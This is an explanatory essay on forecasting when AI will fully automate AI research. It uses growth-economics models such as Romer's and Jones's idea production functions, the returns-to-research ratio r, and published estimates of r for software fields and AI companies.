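# Forecasting when AI will automate AI research: growth models and historical precedents

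## What is being forecast and how a growth model yields a date

AI research consists of tasks such as thinking of changes to AI systems, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI systems already do part of this work. Forecasters try to estimate when they will be able to do all of it, and how fast AI would improve from then on. Improvement could then speed up through a feedback loop, in which better AI systems act as better or more numerous researchers and produce the next improvement sooner.

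Discussion of this loop often runs together four events that can come apart.

| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noticeable help | AI raises the amount of work that human researchers get done, while people still do part of the research |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do all the work of a company's human researchers at least as well |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour or computing power |
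| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less |

The wording for an intelligence explosion follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose signatories include academics and staff of AI companies. Economists sometimes use the phrase more strictly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), it means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is possible in an equation but presumably not in practice.

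### Good's claim and the reply to it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concludes directly from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

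Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this reasoning premise by premise and found that it depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good required, but the gains would compound to only about 21% over the endless sequence, so intelligence would slowly approach a ceiling instead of exploding.

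Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that diminishing returns of this kind are normal. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Having machines do the research would not help much, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

This refutes Good's "unquestionably", but it does not show that progress must fade. As AI software improves, the automated workforce also grows, which an appeal to diminishing returns alone overlooks. The outcome depends on whether that growth outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas, a factor missing from Good's argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had already framed the question quantitatively, asking how much further improvement results when a system reinvests a given improvement in its own design.

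Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, according to Chalmers. The date was wrong, but that does not affect the argument about what such a machine would do.

AI already helps noticeably with AI research without fully automating it. Chan and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that by May 2026 AI wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. But they also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI could automate the research, companies might keep employing human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

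### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

Distinguishing full automation, acceleration and explosion requires some terms from the economics of growth. Most of the models track one quantity, the efficiency of AI software, written A. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power, or "compute", to reach the same capability. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

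The growth rate of A is its gain over some period divided by its level at the start. The doubling time expresses the same thing in months or years. If A triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, whatever its level. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. An exponential curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart, but its doubling time never changes. Thorstad stresses this distinction between absolute and relative growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, although the second step is larger in absolute terms. Even a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow about a thousandfold. In the growth models, progress accelerates only if the growth rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

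An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. The elasticity that matters most here links the level of A to the speed at which A improves, with the number of human researchers and the stock of compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Below 1, improvements come faster as A rises, but not fast enough to keep up with A itself, so the growth rate falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.
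- At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- Above 1, the growth rate rises. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

The total elasticity is the sum of the effects that a higher A has on its own rate of improvement. One effect is direct, since past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Another comes through AI, since better software makes AI systems more capable and these systems then do more research. The strength of a loop like this is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so a small elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

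AI developers make progress by buying more chips as well as by improving software. Forecasters combine the two in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by A. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include one that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and another that software efficiency in the first stage of training grows about threefold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 12- to 15-fold a year.

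The split matters because the two sources respond to automation at different speeds. A developer can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note. Many models therefore hold compute fixed to test whether software alone could keep progress accelerating. Past progress is harder to divide this way because some software improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so part of what looks like software progress may have needed the extra chips.

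Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already helps research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI, a figure they consider very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025, the reported gain comes to about 9% a point. By this estimate, AI's help falls short of the threshold, though the gain per point appears to be rising. The calculation is rough and assumes, for example, that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year.

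That threshold does not require full automation. Progress could in principle begin to accelerate by itself while people still did some of the research, at least until their remaining tasks became a bottleneck, an input that limits overall progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. The four events therefore don't have to happen in a fixed order.

Self-sustaining acceleration need not be explosive, either. In a worked example by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. If each doubling instead takes 97% as long as the one before, progress still accelerates by itself, but the same tenfold increase takes more than eleven years.

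Acceleration can also stop early. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Total compute can then fall by no more than half, however much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops early a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising AI software without improving as much at most economically valuable work.

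Even without such limits, accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that some quantities outgrow every exponential yet remain finite at every date. Many published models reach infinity partly because of the type of equation their builders chose.

### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast of this kind has four parts. The first is an equation that gives the speed of software improvement from the research effort and the current level of the software. The second is a set of measured values for the equation's parameters, the most important being how quickly ideas get harder to find. The third is a projection of how the share of research that AI does will rise from its present level to 100%. The fourth is the rate at which software is improving when the calculation begins.

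In their 17-month example, Chan and colleagues assume that full automation has already happened. The equation and its parameters then give the 76%, and the starting speed gives the 4.5 months. The result is a length of time with no calendar date, and it would be the same whether full automation came in 2028 or in 2060.

The date comes from the path for AI's share. No law of economics determines this path, so forecasters generally extrapolate it from a measure of what AI can do. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating the faster trend, they tentatively predict that AI systems will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. A forecaster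 must still decide what task length counts as full automation and whether the trend will speed up or slow down.

Those decisions can matter more than everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note that uses a model with eight parameters instead, reports that one of the 33 could by itself move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. It is part of the path, and knowing precisely how fast ideas get harder to find would not determine its value.

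The equation and its parameters largely determine the course of progress after full automation, but they also affect when full automation happens. AI that does part of the research already speeds up progress and so brings full automation closer, by an amount that depends on the equation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group now expected smaller speed-ups beforehand. A forecaster who ignores this early feedback can get a date from the path alone.

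The starting speed affects both. Estimates of software progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. In the 17-month example, with nothing else changed, a threefold rate lengthens the time to about 29 months and a tenfold rate shortens it to about 14.

Full automation might also raise the starting speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Unless something else held it back, a workforce of that size would speed up progress at once. Whether the pace then kept rising or fell would depend on diminishing returns, so full automation could bring a period of very fast progress even if the acceleration did not sustain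 itself. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump and starts at today's pace.

### Why forecasters argue from analogies

No field of research has yet been fully automated, so the parameter values come from fields in which people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues are explicit about this substitution. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments into one measure of effort, which lets them use data on human effort to estimate the effect of AI effort.

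The record also covers much slower growth than an intelligence explosion would involve. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have checked these growth models against rates of a few per cent a year. They calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

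Older technologies offer a different comparison, since many helped to improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But people still did the parts of the design that the tools could not, whereas the forecasts concern a loop in which people do none of the work. The comparison could mislead in either direction. Chan and colleagues suggest that an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional mind. If so, a count of automated researchers overstates what a large but mediocre workforce can do and understates what a more capable one would add.

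## The equation for producing ideas, applied to AI software

Growth economists call the equation at the centre of such a forecast an idea production function. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. apply a 1995 version to AI. That version replaced an earlier equation whose predictions did not match what happened in the twentieth century.

### Romer's equation and the postwar evidence

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) treats technology as a stock of designs, which are instructions for making things. Any number of people can use the same design at once. A firm that has spent 10,000 hours designing a disk drive needs a second factory and more workers to double its output, but it doesn't need a second design. Researchers can also share designs. A patent stops rivals from making the product, but they can still learn from the patent.

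Romer assumed that new designs appear at a speed proportional both to the number of researchers and to the stock of designs, A:

dA/dt = constant × researchers × A

Here dA/dt is the amount added to A per year. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which equals the constant times the number of researchers. A fixed group of researchers therefore keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling the group doubles that rate.

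Past discoveries plausibly make researchers more productive. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because of what has been learned since. Exact proportionality is a much stronger claim, because it means that doubling the stock of knowledge always doubles what each researcher adds. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Assuming proportionality made the algebra easier, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

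Jones (1995) tested Romer's equation against the postwar record. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. The equation predicts that productivity growth should also have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany. In Japan the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, yet productivity growth fell, as it did in France. The equation could still hold if some other factor had cancelled the effect of an exponential rise in research effort in several countries at once, but Jones found it hard to think of one. Productivity across a whole economy is a crude measure of what research produces, but the predicted rise was so large that some of it should have been visible.

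### Jones's repair

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept Romer's framework but dropped the exact proportionality. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, the repaired equation is:

dA/dt = E^lambda × A^(1 − beta)

The speed of progress equals research effort, E, raised to the power lambda, times A raised to the power 1 minus beta. The equation leaves out a constant that only sets the units.

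Lambda is the percentage rise in the speed of progress when effort rises by one per cent. If lambda is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If it is 0.7, twice the effort gives only about 62% more. Beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises:

- At a beta of 0, the equation is Romer's, and a fixed group of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate.
- Between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but by less than in proportion.
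- At exactly 1, they neither help nor hinder. A fixed group adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.
- Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

Other papers use different notation. Jones writes phi for the exponent on A, so phi equals 1 minus beta, and Romer's case is phi = 1. Ord's r is a different quantity from the r defined below, so the threshold derived here does not apply to it.

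Dividing the equation by A shows what growth requires:

growth rate of A = E^lambda / A^beta

More effort raises the growth rate, and a higher level of technology lowers it. The rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the workforce grows at a rate n, the top grows at lambda times n. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at beta times g. Setting the two equal gives:

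g = lambda × n / beta

With a lambda of 1 and a beta of 2, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technical progress of 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. With a constant workforce and a beta of 1, each doubling of A would take twice as long as the one before.

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives the same result for a lambda of 1. It shows that a policy that moves a larger share of workers into research permanently raises the level of income but only temporarily raises its growth rate, and that steady growth requires the workforce to keep growing.

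The repaired equation can explain why growth stayed flat while the number of researchers multiplied, but its steady-growth formula fits the economy only loosely. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that rising education and research intensity had left the American economy far from a steady state. Neither can rise forever. The share of workers doing research, for example, cannot exceed 100%.

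Other economists instead repaired Romer's equation by assuming that a larger population also creates more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each kind stays the same. Growth then no longer rises with population, and it can continue even if the population stops growing. Jones shows that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in step with the population. If it grows more slowly, the equation again falsely predicts ever faster growth, and if it grows faster, steady growth again depends on a growing population. If automated researchers also spread out over more and more problems, extra copies would do less for progress on any one of them.

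### Letting AI do the research

In all these models, the number of researchers depends on population, schooling and people's choice of career. Better technology does not itself produce more researchers. Romer explains that copying a design costs almost nothing, but a skill such as the ability to add is tied to one human body, and teaching it to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first. AI allows research skill to be copied like a design. Once a developer has trained a system that can do research, the developer can run as many copies as its computing power allows.

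Better software then enlarges the workforce. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of compute on which it runs AI researchers. If a software improvement doubles A by halving the compute that each researcher needs, the company can run twice as many. Research effort becomes:

E = compute × A

Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting it into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A = compute^lambda × A^(lambda − beta)

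While people did the research, a higher A could only lower the growth rate. Once AI does the research, a higher A also raises research effort, with a strength of lambda, while still making ideas harder to find, with a strength of beta. With compute fixed, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which is larger. Chan and colleagues call the ratio of the two the returns to research, r = lambda / beta.

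| Returns to research | Time for each doubling of A | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | Longer than the one before | The growth rate falls and progress fades |
| r equal to 1 | The same as the one before | Constant exponential growth |
| r above 1 | Shorter than the one before | Self-sustaining acceleration |

The elasticities give the same result. A 1 per cent rise in A changes the speed of progress by (1 − beta) per cent directly and by lambda per cent through the larger workforce. The total exceeds 1 per cent exactly when lambda exceeds beta.

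In Romer's original equation beta is zero, so full automation would guarantee acceleration for any positive lambda. The postwar evidence shows that ideas do get harder to find, which means beta is positive, so whether full automation of AI research would lead to acceleration depends on the measured values of lambda and beta.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates how the two forces compete with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling software efficiency takes two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the third needs 18, the four researchers then running take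 four and a half. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the work instead grows by half each time, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting shorter. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

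Exactly constant growth would require r to equal 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might still keep growth roughly constant by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow.

Forecasters can try to measure r before full automation. In the steady-growth formula, technology grows r times as fast as the human research workforce, so r is also the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles. If software efficiency has doubled more than once for each doubling of human effort, the equation predicts that AI could keep progress accelerating after taking over the work. This prediction assumes that a unit of AI effort has the same effect as a unit of human effort, and that compute for experiments does not limit progress.

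Even with r below 1, AI can sustain much faster progress than human researchers could. The result that progress fades assumes fixed compute, but AI companies keep buying chips. If compute grows at a rate n and r is below 1, A eventually grows at a steady rate of lambda × n / (beta − lambda). With a lambda of 0.7 and a beta of 1, software efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast as compute. A human workforce growing at the same rate n would sustain software growth of only 0.7 × n. The feedback loop therefore more than triples steady growth in this case, although it cannot sustain an acceleration. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic literature and reaches the broadly similar conclusion that AI that produces knowledge lets capital "self-improve", which speeds up growth.

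### A worked example, accelerating and fading

The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues uses a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. That makes r about 1.39. Lambda minus beta is 0.39, so each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% (1/1.31) as long as the one before.

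For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and begin with one of 4.5 months, roughly today's pace for training efficiency. The nine together take:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

By then A has risen 512-fold, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result reverses if lambda is 0.7 and beta is 1, because r is then 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases.

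| Doubling of A | Lambda 1.40, beta 1.01 | Lambda 0.7, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 15.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine together | About 17 months | About 107 months |

In the fading case, A rises only about eightfold in the first 17 months, and by then the growth rate has fallen to a little over half its starting value. The full 512-fold improvement takes almost nine years, compared with a little under three and a half years at a constant pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

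The two cases look almost the same at first. A doubles in the first four and a half months in both, and the next doubling takes 3.4 months in one case and 5.5 in the other. Someone with noisy measurements of software efficiency might need to see several doublings to tell the cases apart.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the ratio of lambda to beta, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. Forethought also works through a case with an r of 0.7 that leaves out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting lambda to 1. Beta is then about 1.43, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, instead of 23%.

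In Forethought's case, progress starts fast and then slows. The first doubling after full automation takes only a month. Despite the slowdown, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including gains from hardware.

### How well the equation fits AI

A lambda of 1.40 is unusual because it means that doubling research effort makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other far more than they hindered each other. Jones expected lambda to be at most 1. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's efforts, and Chan and colleagues add that some of the most valuable research may be hard to divide among many people.

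The effect of capping lambda at 1 in the worked example depends on whether beta or r stays fixed. If beta remains 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and growth becomes almost constant instead of accelerating. If r remains 1.39, beta has to fall to about 0.72. Each doubling then takes about 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Holding r fixed seems more natural, because only the ratio of lambda to beta can be estimated from a field's steady growth. In that case, the high lambda makes the acceleration faster but doesn't cause it. If beta were estimated separately, the cap would reduce the acceleration more.

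The step from software efficiency to research effort is another weak point. A measures efficiency, and a system with a higher A is not necessarily more intelligent. The equation E = compute × A fits best when software needs less compute to run, since the company can then run more copies of the same researcher. Existing estimates of r for AI are instead based on how much compute a system needs for training. Forethought guessed in 2025 that training efficiency and running efficiency were both doubling about every six months, so the two may improve together. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

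More efficient training mainly gives a company a more capable system for the same compute. Forethought points out that developers usually prefer to use their gains for capability, as when OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although OpenAI also released a cheaper version of GPT-3.5. To keep effort proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these capability gains, which they call potentially questionable.

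Cunningham and colleagues treat AI capabilities as a separate step between software efficiency and research. If a one per cent rise in A raises effective research effort by s per cent, progress accelerates only when s times lambda exceeds beta. With a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, s has to be above about 0.72. At an s of 0.5, the accelerating example becomes very similar to the fading one.

The error could also be in the other direction, with s above 1, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Even the fading example would accelerate if s were above about 1.43.

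If AI researchers need a lot of compute, that is less of a problem for the threshold. Forethought considers the possibility that the first systems able to automate the work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. This would lower the constant k, and so the starting speed, but it wouldn't change lambda, beta or r. Progress would still accelerate if r is above 1.

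The equation is least convincing when effort jumps suddenly, as it would if full automation replaced thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions. Taken literally, it implies that a thousandfold rise in effort would speed up progress about 16,000-fold if lambda is 1.40, and about 126-fold if lambda is 0.7. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would at first cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, which is only a three- to sixfold speedup. A thousandfold rise in effort would have that small an effect only if lambda were between about 0.16 and 0.26.

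Limited compute for experiments could explain much of the gap, and Chan and colleagues leave that limit out of their worked example for simplicity. Even without a sudden jump at the start, the automated workforce in that example grows 512-fold over the 17 months, and lambda has to stay at 1.40 throughout.

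## Estimates of the returns to AI research

On a steady growth path, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

For example, between 1948 and 2014 productivity in the American economy grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r is 1.41 / 5.15, or about 0.27. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by about a fifth, whereas it would double productivity if r were 1.

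The data come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), who reported a similar value of about 0.32 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They also found that computer chips, farming and drug development each required more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

Even in such fields, r can be high. Forethought cites earlier work that put r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Chip research became much harder, but computing power per dollar grew several times faster than research spending. That spending also paid for equipment, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

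Bloom and colleagues left out some technologies because they could not match the progress to the research behind it. For example, light became cheaper through work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all that research. Estimates for AI have the same problem.

### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked the simple division against fuller statistical methods. For the American economy, they got almost the same answer, an r of about 0.25. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling lambda and beta apart. The data could not rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect on productivity, so they do not establish on their own that research drove this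 growth.

Better data are available for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024 its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a model fitted to 255 readings of the program's efficiency gives 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1. The division is valid only if efficiency is growing at its steady long-run rate, and Stockfish's was growing temporarily faster. With the fitted lambda of 0.39 and beta of 0.48, tests growing by 23% a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The tests also use computing power, so this r measures the return to experiments more than the return to labour.

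For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
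| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A field can progress slowly and still have high returns to research. Linear programming improved about one-eighth as fast as computer vision, but the central estimate of its r is also above 1 because its research community grew slowly too.

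These estimates rest on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues began with an extremely wide range for r, centred on 1, and narrowed it with a single growth rate for each field. With so little data, they could not test whether the equation fits these fields. Some of the growth rates are also rough. The two-year figure for logic solvers relies on another paper's finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years. For reinforcement learning, "efficiency" means needing less training experience, which is not the same as needing less computing power.

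In 2025, Forethought adjusted these estimates by judgement. It raised r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and for techniques that make models run faster. It allowed up to another factor of two for new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and an acceleration driven by software alone would not have that growth.

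Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied Erdil and colleagues' method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They say they measured effort by the number of published papers, but Chan and colleagues say the measure was the number of authors. The central estimates, which the 17-month example uses, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend both below and above the threshold.

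Ho and Whitfill also made a second estimate that replaces papers with the resources of one company, OpenAI, from late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff one-third. In continuously compounded rates, the calculation is:

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85 = about 1.15

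r = 1.10 / 1.15 = about 0.96

The figure of 1.10 corresponds to software efficiency tripling every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency both triple every year, which puts r at 1. Estimates based on company resources are thus lower than the estimate for language models based on papers, probably because leading companies expanded faster than the published literature.

### How fast software improves

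An error in the measured rate of software progress directly causes an error in r. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its rougher studies over shorter periods gave doubling times of four to six months for translation and 25 days for the video game Dota.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. According to an informal analysis that Forethought cites, the cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought's estimate of a six-month doubling time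 for both training and running efficiency is a compromise between these two figures.

The table shows the values of r that several published rates imply if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Because the rates cover different periods, these values illustrate how sensitive r is to the rate used and are not rival estimates.

| What the rate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
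|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| First stage of training, largest scale | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| First stage of training, the most common estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whole process of building a model, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Whole process of building a model, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Most estimates of r count only gains in pretraining, the first stage of training. They are therefore too low if their measure of research effort includes the people who made later improvements. These improvements can be large. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single technique applied after training often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. By another estimate, the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length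 before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run.

Forethought's correction, at its maximum of a factor of two, would turn a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one. Of the two estimates for the whole process, the higher one supports a correction of about that size, but the lower one would raise r by only 14%.

Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale have the opposite effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Using all the improvements at once gave a gain of only 7.9-fold.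 Even with other papers' estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, the total at small scale was below 100-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

They then compared models of different sizes and found that most improvements saved the same proportion of compute at every size, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. The Transformer needed about 1/8 as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the change from LSTMs to early Transformers alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a reduction of about 3,360-fold,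 or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore have appeared to make software progress relative to an LSTM every year. Much of that progress came from using an existing invention at a larger scale. If compute stopped growing, these gains would stop too, so an r taken from the historical record is too high for an acceleration driven by software alone. Whether there is any measured progress can even depend on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of increasingly large models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

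The direction of this bias is clearer than its size. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and the result for 2023 depends on extending a trend far beyond that size. The paper acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. It also includes no experiments on training data, and its total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

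Another reason to expect r to fall is that software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware. As software approaches its physical limits, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought argues that the sooner full automation arrives, the more likely r is to still be above 1 at that point.

### What counts as research effort

Counting papers or authors can make estimates of r too high or too low. Language models rely on ideas from elsewhere in AI. The Transformer, for example, uses a type of shortcut between layers inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers would miss. Such omissions bias the estimate only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research counted. A young field often grows faster than the research around it because it starts from a small base. When it does, a narrow count exaggerates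 the growth in effort and makes r too low.

Ho and Whitfill think their estimate from OpenAI's resources could also overstate the growth in effort and so understate r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the company. But they also give a reason to leave academics out: ideas developed on small computers may not work in the largest models. If people joining a fast-growing field are less productive than those already there, a headcount also overstates the growth in effort and understates r.

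Research work done by AI is a newer omission from these estimates. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research. A recent estimate of r would be too high if it counted the software gains from AI's work but not the AI labour itself.

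The largest downward correction is for compute. AI companies acquired more chips while hiring more researchers, so counting papers attributes the extra chips' contribution to the researchers. With Ho and Whitfill's weights for labour and compute, a 1% increase in labour alone raises effort by only a third of 1%, so they divide r by three when compute is fixed. This lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, and the estimate for OpenAI to about 0.3. The original r would have to be above 3 to stay above the threshold, and only the very top of the range for language models is that high.

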